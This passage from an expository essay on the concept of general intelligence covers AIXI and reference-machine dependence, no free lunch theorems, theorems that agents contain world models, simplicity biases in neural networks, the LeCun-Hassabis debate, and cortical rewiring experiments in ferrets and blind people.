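V is again expected performance, here the total reward on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure the chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The table helps a little in a vast number of simple environments, while Deep Blue is useless outside one fairly complex one. A program that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide, where an agent that maximises only the next reward rests at the bottom and never climbs. AIXI gets the top score by construction. The no free lunch theorems don't rule this out, because they average over all possible worlds equally, whereas this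 measure gives simple worlds more weight.

The programs' lengths depend on the computer that runs them, which theorists call the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, a coin-guessing game and chess. A chess specialist scores 1.0 at chess and 0.1 at coin guessing, while a simple learner scores 0.1 at chess and 0.8 at coin guessing.

| Agent | Machine A (coins 3 bits, chess 6 bits) | Machine B (coins 7 bits, chess 2 bits) |
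| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess specialist | 0.1/8 + 1.0/64 = 0.028 | 0.1/128 + 1.0/4 = 0.251 |
| Simple learner | 0.8/8 + 0.1/64 = 0.102 | 0.8/128 + 0.1/4 = 0.031 |

The learner wins easily on machine A and loses badly on machine B, though both agents are the same in each case. Machine B has the rules of chess built in, so a very short program can start a game.

Legg and Hutter defended the measure in 2007 by arguing that Kolmogorov complexity hardly depends on the machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes each length by no more than the length of the translator. This defence works well for prediction, where a 20-bit translator raises the limit on total error by about 7 and the limit is still finite. But the measure puts the length in an exponent, where a few bits matter a lot. In the table, no length changes by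 more than 4 bits, but one weight is multiplied by 16 and the other is divided by 16.

### How a bad machine ruins AIXI

Hutter himself later showed how serious this is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes its results as "entirely negative". Its main construction starts with any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter then design an environment that acts normally as long as the agent keeps to this behaviour, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it, which they call hell. They choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so the environment gets nearly all the weight.

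An AIXI built on that machine does nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than a small reward, such as 0.01. It gives about 99 percent of the weight to the environment with the hell in it, so any other action looks worse. It never corrects this mistake through experience, because the two kinds of environment look identical to an agent that always does nothing. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, AIXI can get stuck with a rule that is right one time in three, and score lower than an agent that guesses at random.

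Leike and Hutter proved, in a corollary titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", that AIXI with a badly chosen machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence. Any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, gets nearly the highest possible score under some machine. An older result was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They showed that every agent has this property, because for each one there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since it depends on the choice of machine.

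Solomonoff's predictor avoids this trap because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it took. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. The proofs therefore support a universal theory of prediction much better than a universal theory of action.

### Objections and replies

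AIXI's other well-known defect is that no computer can run it. The procedure requires knowing which programs will reproduce the data, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer questions of this sort in every case. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. No one can check a sequence for every regularity, but the definition is still right, and a definition tied to a fixed list of tests would be worse because someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all.

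This is a fair defence of a definition, but a less convincing defence of AIXI as a theory, which is what Ngo objects to. He doesn't count brute-force approaches like AIXI as a simple account of intelligence, for the same reason that he doesn't count physics as a simple account of biology. An exact simulation of a frog's atoms would predict what the frog does without answering a biologist's questions about it. Salamon and colleagues, who lean towards the unified view, concede much of this. They think Solomonoff induction doesn't show whether any equally general algorithm could run on realistic hardware, or whether such an algorithm would be simple.

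Hutter proved in 2002 that one fixed algorithm can solve any well-defined problem within a factor of 5 of the best provable running time. AIXI isn't a practical theory, and this result doesn't seem to be one either, because the guarantee also allows an extra fixed delay that Salamon and colleagues call impractically large.

Defenders have tried to repair the dependence on the machine in several ways:

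- **Find a natural machine.** Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another. Leike and Hutter report that the ranking he needed doesn't exist.
- **Require short translators.** This limits how much anyone can hide in a machine, but someone must still choose the machine to translate from. With a threshold of 0.01, the machine that produces the fear of hell can imitate a normal one with only 7 extra bits.
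- **Make the agent explore.** A variant called BayesExp eventually does well on average whatever the machine. To get there it must take actions that it expects to be extremely costly or dangerous, and it can also satisfy the guarantee by walking into a trap where nothing it does matters any more.

The lack of built-in knowledge is also a practical problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, since agents that start out knowing about our world do better in it. In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2012), Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues accept this and propose keeping a small universal learner at the core, while adding perception, planning, memory and attention as biases that speed it up without limiting what it can eventually learn. A direct search for the program behind a single image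 would have to consider more than 10^100,000 alternatives, so the learner would rely mostly on these biases. They write that the universal core of a finished system "can be almost invisible".

That concession brings the compromise close to the patchwork view. If most of the engineering goes into the biases, knowing that the core is simple helps a builder little. But the universal part still lets the system learn regularities that no one anticipated, which a collection of fixed modules can't do.

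### Networks that approximate the ideal

Researchers have recently studied how much of the guarantee holds for systems that people can build. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed generating random programs of limited length and running time and training a neural network to predict their outputs. A network that predicts this mixture of outputs as well as possible has to behave like Solomonoff's weighted vote over those programs. As the limits rise, the target gets closer to full Solomonoff induction. Language models also learn by predicting sequences from a very broad mixture, so some researchers describe them as rough approximations to the same ideal. However, human writing is a very different mixture from the output of random programs.

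Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much more error an imperfect network can make than the ideal predictor. They define the network's shortfall, η, as its extra prediction loss in bits, summed over the whole sequence and averaged over the training mixture. Averaged over worlds in their training proportions, the additional error is at most a constant times η. In a single world of complexity K, the additional error can be as large as roughly η × 2^K. For a 20-bit world, the ideal predictor's error is at most about 7, but a shortfall of 0.01 bits allows an additional error on the order of 10,000.

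Li and Teng's proof uses a network that predicts perfectly except after one rare opening sequence, where it guesses at random for a long time. This barely raises its average error, because the opening almost never occurs. But in a world that always begins that way, the network guesses at random for thousands of steps. Li and Teng think this helps explain why models with excellent average scores can fail on unusual tasks. This is a worst case, and the errors of real networks may not be concentrated this way. Still, approximation preserves the guarantee on average but can lose it in particular worlds, and the original attraction was good performance in every computable world. The possible penalty is inversely proportional to a world's share of the training mixture, so a builder who wants reliable performance on a rare kind of task has to know which kind and add data for it.

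Work on approximation for systems that act goes back at least to Monte-Carlo AIXI, a 2011 program that sampled possible futures instead of summing over all of them and learned small games such as noughts and crosses. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) returns to the problem. Approximation is harder for systems that act than for systems that only predict, because prediction errors can change what the system does, and therefore what it observes.

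### What a capable agent must contain

Other theorems show what must be inside an agent if it performs well. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the best-known early example in 1970, under the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator here is anything that keeps a system steady, like a thermostat.

The slogan is stronger than the theorem. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible follows a fixed rule, with one definite action for each state. Conant and Ashby call that rule a model. But the rule may assign the same action to every state, so something that always does the same thing could count as a model of its environment.

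Richens and colleagues prove a more substantial result, that anyone who can watch an agent choose between goals can recover its environment's probabilities from those choices. They assume the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and follows a fixed rule, and that for every goal made of up to n steps in order, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside.

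Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with some unknown probability. An experimenter gives a robot an either-or goal for the next 100 pulls: the gate should open at most r times, or it should open more than r times. The robot's first move commits it to one of the two. When r is 0, a competent robot goes for "more than r", and when r is 100 it goes for "at most r". It switches near the typical number of openings, so a switch at 30 shows that the gate opens about 30 percent of the time. The experimenter repeats this for every state, action and outcome. The error in each recovered probability P is at most

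√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 30 percent and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points when n is 101, and 0.7 points when n is 10,001. Long plans therefore require accurate knowledge. The theorem guarantees much less accuracy for rare events. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the error at n = 101 can be nearly five times that probability, so a capable agent might be badly wrong about how often accidents happen.

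The theorem does not apply to agents that only pursue immediate results. These agents need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how much more likely it is, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from their choices. The team also tested their method for recovering the probabilities on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

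Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see, and showed that far fewer goals are enough. The extension to hidden environments is weaker than it sounds, because the experimenter still states the goals in terms of the hidden states. This is why it covers even a world in which every state looks the same to the agent. To do well, the agent must know the odds of events it can't observe, and it may achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the real probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also break the result, since wandering at random is good enough for the goals in his proof.

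Within their assumptions, these theorems count against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's famous 1991 position that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They are right about the finished agent, but their conclusion is less informative about how to build one. An engineer can still train an agent without writing down a model, and if the training succeeds, the agent will have learned one.

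The theorems also do little to settle the dispute between the unified and patchwork views, because an agent can contain a model of the world without having a simple design. The recovered model is a table of probabilities. For the test environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, the table has 2,000 entries, many of them zero. For an environment with a million states and ten actions, it would have ten trillion. The proof doesn't require the agent to store this information compactly, in one place, or even in a form that it uses for planning. An enormous lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. So would a mind with a separate module for each part of its environment, as long as the modules together chose well.

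People use the phrase "world model" for several kinds of system, which makes some of this variety easy to miss. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes predictive models of motion, video generators and learned simulators. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system that simulates the environments in which language-model agents work, cites the theorem as proof that general agents need a world model. It then tries one design that keeps the model separate from the agent and another that combines them, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

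The theorems establish a requirement for every agent that can carry out long plans in a given environment, whatever the agent is made of. This is a general principle, though it concerns what an agent must know and not how it works. That knowledge can be compact if the environment follows a few laws, but no agent, however clever, can have a compact model of a world of unrelated facts.

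## Proofs that no learner is best everywhere, and the structure of the real world

If facts were unrelated to one another, experience would not help predict anything new, and every way of learning would be equally useless. In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready formalized this idea in a set of proofs called the no free lunch theorems. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* claims that Wolpert's result "calls the whole of science into question". People often cite the theorems as proof that no general method of learning can exist.

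The version for learning from labelled examples comes from Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Take a finite set of inputs, each with a true label of yes or no, and show a learner the labels of some of them. Score the learner only on the inputs it hasn't seen. Then average the score over every possible way of labelling the inputs, giving each way the same weight. For every learner, the result is

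average error on unseen inputs = 1/2

so a coin toss does just as well. This holds when the score simply counts right and wrong answers, but some other ways of scoring errors break it.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a matching result for search, such as looking for the highest point in a landscape. If there are |X| places to look and |Y| possible heights, both finite, there are |Y|^|X| possible landscapes. With 10 places and 5 heights, that makes about 9.8 million. A search algorithm is a rule that picks the next unvisited place on the basis of the heights found so far. For any two algorithms a and b, and any list d of m heights,

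Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where the sum runs over every landscape f, and P is the probability that the algorithm finds exactly that list in its first m steps. Any score calculated from the list therefore has the same average for both algorithms. Over all landscapes, a climber who always heads uphill is no better at finding peaks than one who always heads downhill. The theorem ignores repeat visits and computing time.

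### Three berries and eight worlds

A case with three inputs is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a traveller finds a red, a blue and a white berry, and each berry's label is either "safe to eat" or "unsafe to eat". There are then eight possible worlds. The traveller learns the labels of the red and blue berries and has to guess the white berry's label.

| Red, blue | Worlds left | Chance that white is safe, equal weights | Chance that white is safe, simple rules favoured |
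| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes, yes | yes-yes-yes, yes-yes-no | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| yes, no | yes-no-yes, yes-no-no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| no, yes | no-yes-yes, no-yes-no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| no, no | no-no-yes, no-no-no | 1/2 | 1/5 |

Whatever the first two labels are, two worlds remain possible, and the white berry's label differs between them. Any guess is right in one and wrong in the other, so every learner is right in exactly four of the eight worlds.

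The last column breaks the tie by giving a weight of 4 to each of the two simplest worlds, "all the berries are safe" and "none of them is", and a weight of 1 to each of the other six. This is a small version of Solomonoff's preference for short programs. A learner that predicts the white berry will match whenever the other two agree is right 10 times in 14, or 71 percent of the time. A contrarian that predicts the opposite is right 29 percent of the time.

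Unequal weights don't automatically favour the sensible learner, however. If the two heavy worlds are the ones where the white berry breaks a pattern set by the other two, the contrarian wins by the same margin. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, makes this point against critics who think it is enough to observe that real problems are not evenly spread. A learner's average performance is

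Σ P(f) × (performance on f)

where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f. What matters is how well the learner fits the actual probabilities, which Wolpert calls alignment.

Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data and choosing whichever method predicts it best. Anti-cross-validation chooses the method that predicts it worst. The two do equally well when averaged evenly over all possible worlds. Wolpert grants that worlds in which anti-cross-validation wins are hard to construct, and that no scientist would use it, but he says nobody has managed to write down the assumption that justifies preferring cross-validation.

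Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reply that Wolpert has the burden of proof backwards, and that anyone who calls all algorithms equivalent must justify weighting all worlds equally. That weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next label stays at fifty-fifty however many examples one has seen. By 2020 Wolpert was describing the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and denying that he recommended it, so the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests.

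Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker theorem that does not rely on averaging. Any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias that suits some worlds and not others.

### The argument that general intelligence is impossible

The popular argument from these theorems runs as follows:

1. Averaged evenly over all possible problems, no learner does better than chance.
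2. The problems that minds meet in the real world are spread evenly over all possible problems.
3. A general intelligence would have to do better than chance, on average, on real problems.
4. Therefore, general intelligence is impossible.

Premise 1 is Wolpert's theorem, and premise 3 is a modest assumption. Premise 2 is the weak one, because nearly all possible problems have no pattern. If someone labels 1,000 inputs by tossing a coin, there is less than a one in 500,000 chance that any program at least 20 bits shorter than the list of labels can reproduce it. An average that weights all possible problems equally is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

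If premise 2 were true, the world would be noise, and specialised mechanisms would fail along with general ones. A network trained on known proteins, for example, could only guess at new ones. The patchwork view, that separate mechanisms solve separate problems, therefore contradicts premise 2, so the argument can't support it.

The weaker theorem soundly supports a more modest conclusion, that no learner does best in every possible world. This rules out a universal learner that works from data alone. A learner could still do well on all the problems people care about, if those problems have enough in common.

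It is also compatible with general procedures that take their assumptions as a separate input. A common method is to choose, from a given list of rules, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. Mathematicians can prove that for any finite list, with enough data, the chosen rule will probably do nearly as well on new cases as the best rule on the list. A doctor and a weather forecaster can use the same procedure with different lists. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms work this way and are always justified relative to the list. Whether the patchwork view or the unified view is right about most of the work depends on whether every field needs its own carefully made list or one broad list works nearly everywhere.

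### What real data have in common

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give evidence for a broad list in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They argue that short programs can describe data from very different fields, and that neural networks are biased toward such data.

Goldblum and colleagues began with compression. Storing a million yes-or-no labels takes a million bits. Suppose a trained network gives the correct label a probability of 90 percent every time. With a suitable code, each label then takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and the whole list takes about 152,000. Recovering the labels also requires the network, so the method saves space only if the network fits into the remaining 848,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues shrank networks enough to save space on most of the data tables they tried and on two standard collections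 of small photographs. With random labels this would almost never happen. They also proved a no free lunch theorem: if the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier much smaller than the data can do appreciably better than guessing.

Another experiment deliberately used convolutional networks on data they weren't designed for. Engineers designed these networks for images, assuming that neighbouring pixels are related and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. The team took tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on links, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, so neighbouring pixels had no special relationship. The networks still learned to classify new rows well, and a mathematical guarantee based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of that success.

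The team then tested language models on number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and this tendency was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random connection strengths, favoured strings of 0s and 1s that repeat a short pattern. Some of the preference for simplicity therefore comes from the design of the network and not from human writing.

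Goldblum and colleagues also question whether matching a model to a problem takes much human judgement. They calculate that if someone picks the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 held-back examples, there is a more than 99 percent probability that the winner's error rate on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. They admit that training 100 million models is impractical, but the calculation shows that choosing among them takes surprisingly little data. In a smaller practical test, they combined a network that does well on small sets of images with one that does well on large sets, adding a penalty for relying on the second. The combination did well on both small and large sets.

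These results are strong evidence against premise 2, but weaker evidence for the unified view. People collected the datasets in the hope of learning from them, and they don't usually publish benchmarks of random data. A vision network that generalises on airline data may still do worse than a method designed for tables. Also, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, just as AIXI's behaviour depends on the reference machine. Goldblum and colleagues mention a near state-of-the-art vision model that takes only 280 characters of code, but that code uses PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, so much of the relevant knowledge is already in the library.

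They also pointed out that the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most language models since, does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it reads or writes, so it cannot carry out many short programs that need to run for longer. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This lets the models use more computation on harder problems, although the amount of text they can work with remains finite.

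A more basic problem is that data can have a short description and still be unlearnable in practice. A good cipher turns a short key into a stream of digits that a short program can reproduce exactly. Without the key, the stream looks random, and no practical learner can predict it. If the real world were full of ciphers, its data would be simple in Goldblum's sense, but practical learners still couldn't predict it.

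### Sparse compositionality and genericity

Tomaso Poggio, who worked with Marr on vision in the 1970s, has proposed principles that might close this gap. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) compare AI today to electricity between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, when people could build useful devices without a theory to explain them. They offer two candidate laws.

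Sparse compositionality is the idea that useful functions of many inputs consist of small functions, each with only a few inputs. Take the function that returns the highest of eight digits. A table listing the answer for every combination would need 10⁸ rows, or 100 million. A knockout tournament does the same job:

- **Round one:** a = max(x₁, x₂), b = max(x₃, x₄), c = max(x₅, x₆), d = max(x₇, x₈)
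- **Round two:** e = max(a, b), f = max(c, d)
- **Final:** answer = max(e, f)

Each match has two inputs, so its table needs 100 rows, and the tables for all seven matches need 700. Since all seven use the same function, a learner that detects this needs only 100 rows. The three rounds correspond to three layers of a network, which is how Poggio and Gabrieli explain why networks benefit from depth.

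Part of this is a theorem. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently can be decomposed this way, because the computer consists of logic gates with a few inputs each, and the number of gates grows only moderately with the running time. But the theorem also applies to ciphers, since they are efficient to calculate too. And while it guarantees that a suitable arrangement of small parts exists, the learner still has to find it. Poggio and Gabrieli go further than the theorem, writing that no finite learner could generalise without this structure, and that it makes deep networks the right choice for learning from examples.

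Their second law, genericity, is meant to explain how learners find the arrangement. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the connections that reduce the error. This works only if a partly correct network makes fewer errors than a useless one. A partly correct network does make fewer errors in the tournament, because a high digit anywhere raises the likely answer.

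The same seven-match tournament can determine whether an odd number of eight switches are on, if each match computes whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. Seven tables of four rows replace one table of 256. But if the switches are set at random, someone who knows the positions of seven still has only an even chance of being right. Small steps towards the solution don't improve accuracy, and gradient descent has great difficulty with large problems of this sort.

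Poggio and Gabrieli conjecture that real-world functions are rarely so unhelpful. They call a function generic if its character doesn't depend on where the inputs' zero point is. The product xy is not generic. Near zero it has no term in x or y alone, so neither input is informative without the other. Moving the zero point by one unit turns the function into (x + 1)(y + 1) = xy + x + y + 1, in which each input has its own effect. The switch puzzle depends on a similar perfect balance, which a small shift would destroy.

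They acknowledge that genericity is less well established than sparse compositionality. It is a claim about which functions the world contains, so mathematics alone can't prove it, and researchers would have to measure how strong these simple signals are in real data. If both laws hold, they would compactly explain why one learning algorithm works in many fields, which is much of what supporters of the unified view hope for. Engineers would still get little new from them, because layered networks and gradient descent are already standard.

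### Limits that hold even in orderly worlds

Even without noise, any prediction program that a computer can run will fail in some possible world. One such world runs the same program and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the program is wrong every time. This world is still orderly, because its description is only a few lines longer than the program itself, and a different program that included this description would predict it perfectly.

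Shane Legg used this construction in 2006 to prove that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. Solomonoff's method is exempt only because no computer can run it. Legg's proof supports the patchwork view better than the no free lunch theorems do, because it shows that a learner we can build must become more complex to handle a wider range of worlds. However, the worlds that defeat a simple learner in the proof are designed to make its predictions wrong. Weather and chemistry aren't designed to do that, although an opponent who has studied a player's habits chooses moves in much the same way.

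Manuel Blum's speedup theorem of 1967 sets a different limit by showing that some problems have no fastest program. For any computable measure of improvement, such as going from 2^t steps to t steps, there is a problem with yes-or-no answers for which every correct program is slower than another correct program by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. The faster program can be improved on in the same way, and so on without end. Since only finitely many programs exist of any given length, the programs in this chain must eventually exceed any given length.

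Hutter's algorithm comes within a factor of 5 of the best provable running time. This doesn't contradict Blum's theorem, because the comparison covers only programs whose speed can be proved. Blum's problems are artificial, and no one has shown that vision or planning is like them. But his theorem does rule out a single method for finding the fastest solution to every problem.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

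In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether even people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing. People think of themselves as general, he said, but "it's simply an illusion". His main example, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*, was that people play chess badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through many sequences of moves.

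Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", which is performance across all computable environments. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he said that brains and large AI models approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. In principle, he said, a general architecture of this sort can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

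LeCun's chess example is about how well people do a task, while generality is about how many kinds of task they can do. A decathlete can lose every event to a specialist and still be an all-round athlete. Hassabis added that people invented chess, science and the 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar case, noting that people have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than sperm whales in machines they designed. The page treats generality as a matter of degree and concedes that no mature formal theory of it exists.

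Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is weaker than these examples. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, so this property doesn't distinguish a mind from a machine that has learned nothing. Running a program is much easier than discovering which program a problem needs. "Enough time" can also be impractically long. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, so a person who took one second over each would need more than six years to match one second of its work.

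### Is fast adaptation a general ability?

Two months later, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) set out LeCun's case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he co-wrote. They deny confusing the two terms, since they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, but argue that even if they are, limits on time, memory and attention leave people able to handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

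The point about blind spots is reasonable, but the fact that people can handle only a tiny share of all possible functions shows little, because the same is true of any physical system and almost all the other functions are noise. A better measure would be the share of orderly, learnable problems that people can handle, but nobody knows what that share is.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a practical case for specialisation. A system with finite energy that tries to learn infinitely many tasks can devote almost none to each. Training on one task can damage performance on another when the two compete for the same connections. Some large models send each input to a few specialised parts instead of using the whole network, which Goldfeder and colleagues interpret as specialisation inside an apparently general system. Their leading example of success from concentrating on one problem is AlphaFold,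 and they conclude that the same AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry.

The energy argument assumes that nothing learned for one task helps with another. But a child who learns to count doesn't have to learn it separately for apples, coins and days. The two views differ on how much tasks share, and the no free lunch theorem, which the paper cites in support, can't settle that question. The point about competing tasks is better evidence, because it concerns the limited size of real networks. The best finished protein predictor may well be a specialist, but a single general learning procedure could still produce both it and the laundry robot.

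Goldfeder and colleagues come close to saying so in their proposal. They want the field to pursue superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of artificial general intelligence. By this they mean a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure progress by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They say this is closest to the definition of the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, but they object to calling such a system general.

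But most people would call the ability to learn almost any useful task quickly a general ability. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives the example of two people who move to a new town, Alice, who memorises the routes she needs, and Beth, who studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere. Beth's ability to adapt quickly is general because every journey depends on the same streets. Hassabis was also talking about what a system can learn, so this part of the disagreement is largely about what "general" means.

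The no free lunch theorems also apply to fast adaptation. If someone rearranged the streets at random every night, Beth's map would be useless. No learner adapts faster than any other when speed is averaged evenly over all possible tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only tasks that have "utility", but they don't define the word and say that the choice of definition hardly affects their argument.

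A measure of adaptation speed needs weights for its tasks, just as Legg and Hutter needed weights for their environments. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and plumbing in 100 hours, while another takes 20 hours for each. If the two tasks count equally, the second system is faster, with an average of 20 hours against 50.5. If chess counts for 90 percent, the first is faster, with an average of 10.9 hours against 20.

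## Experiments on brains and behaviour

People use the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, to learn skills as different as chess and plumbing. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex runs one basic procedure. Under a microscope, the cortex looks similar almost everywhere, with about six layers of cells and much the same vertical wiring. Its regions differ much less in appearance than in function. Mountcastle argued that a region's function depends mainly on its connections, so visual cortex handles vision because it receives input from the eyes.

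If he was right, auditory cortex that received visual input from early in life should come to work like visual cortex. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this in ferrets and published two papers on it in April 2000.

### Ferrets with rerouted vision

Signals from the eyes normally reach the visual cortex through a relay deep in the brain, and signals from the ears reach the auditory cortex through another nearby. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of ferrets and examined that cortex once the animals had grown up. When the ferrets were a day old, the researchers cut the auditory relay off from its usual inputs and removed one of the structures that fibres from the eyes normally grow into. Some of those fibres grew into the auditory relay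 instead, which then passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

Many cells in normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular tilt. (Nielsen's *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* incorrectly describes them as sensing where a light is coming from.) Neighbouring cells tend to share a preference, and at points called pinwheel centres, patches for all the tilts meet like slices of a pie. The team showed moving stripes to the ferrets and recorded which parts of the cortex became active. They also injected a dye-like tracer to see which cells were connected.

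| | Normal auditory cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal visual cortex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response to stripes | None detected | Strong | Strong |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | None | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Clusters of connected cells per injection | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Regularity of the clusters | Low | Medium | High |

Individual cells in the rewired cortex were as selective for tilt as cells in normal visual cortex, but the map they formed was much less orderly, with larger patches, less regular spacing and a quarter as many pinwheel centres. The sideways connections within the cortex had also become more like those of visual cortex. The surgery hadn't touched these connections, so the incoming activity must have shaped them. Sharma and colleagues took the remaining differences as a sign that activity's influence is limited. Sur likewise said in MIT News' *MIT researcher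 finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn* that experience does not "write on a blank slate".

In the second paper, the laboratory tested whether the animals could use these signals. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the design. The researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain, then trained the animal to go left when it saw a light with the normal side and right when it heard a sound. Next they showed it a light that only the rewired side could process. The ferrets went left, whereas they would have gone right if they had taken the light for a sound. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though their vision through this pathway was less sharp than normal.

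*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a further check. The ferrets still responded to light after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side. When the researchers then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, responses to light collapsed but responses to sound remained. The ferrets had therefore been using the rewired cortex to respond to light. This doesn't show what the light looked like to them, since an animal might go left simply because the signal was unlike any sound it knew.

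Jeff Hawkins's book *On Intelligence* (2004) popularized these experiments among AI researchers as evidence for a single cortical learning algorithm. Nielsen more cautiously calls them limited evidence for common principles, because the tests covered only crude aspects of vision. Both papers also concern two primary sensory areas, the parts of the cortex most likely to resemble each other.

### Visual cortex in people born blind

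Blindness from birth lets researchers study, without surgery, how the use of brain regions changes. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several decades of brain scans. In many cases, a region keeps its usual job but gets its information from another sense. For example, the area that tracks visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and moving touch in blind people. Areas that respond when sighted people see faces and places also respond when blind people feel models of them.

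Other findings don't fit that pattern. *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) reports that the visual cortex of people born blind responds to the grammar of spoken sentences and to the difficulty of equations. Grammar and algebra have very little in common with detecting edges. According to Xiao and colleagues, blind people with stronger responses in the visual cortex do better on tests of complicated grammar. Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) argue in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* that young cortex can take on many unrelated functions. They borrow "pluripotent" from biology, where it describes cells that can still turn into many kinds of tissue.

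### Are the capacities new?

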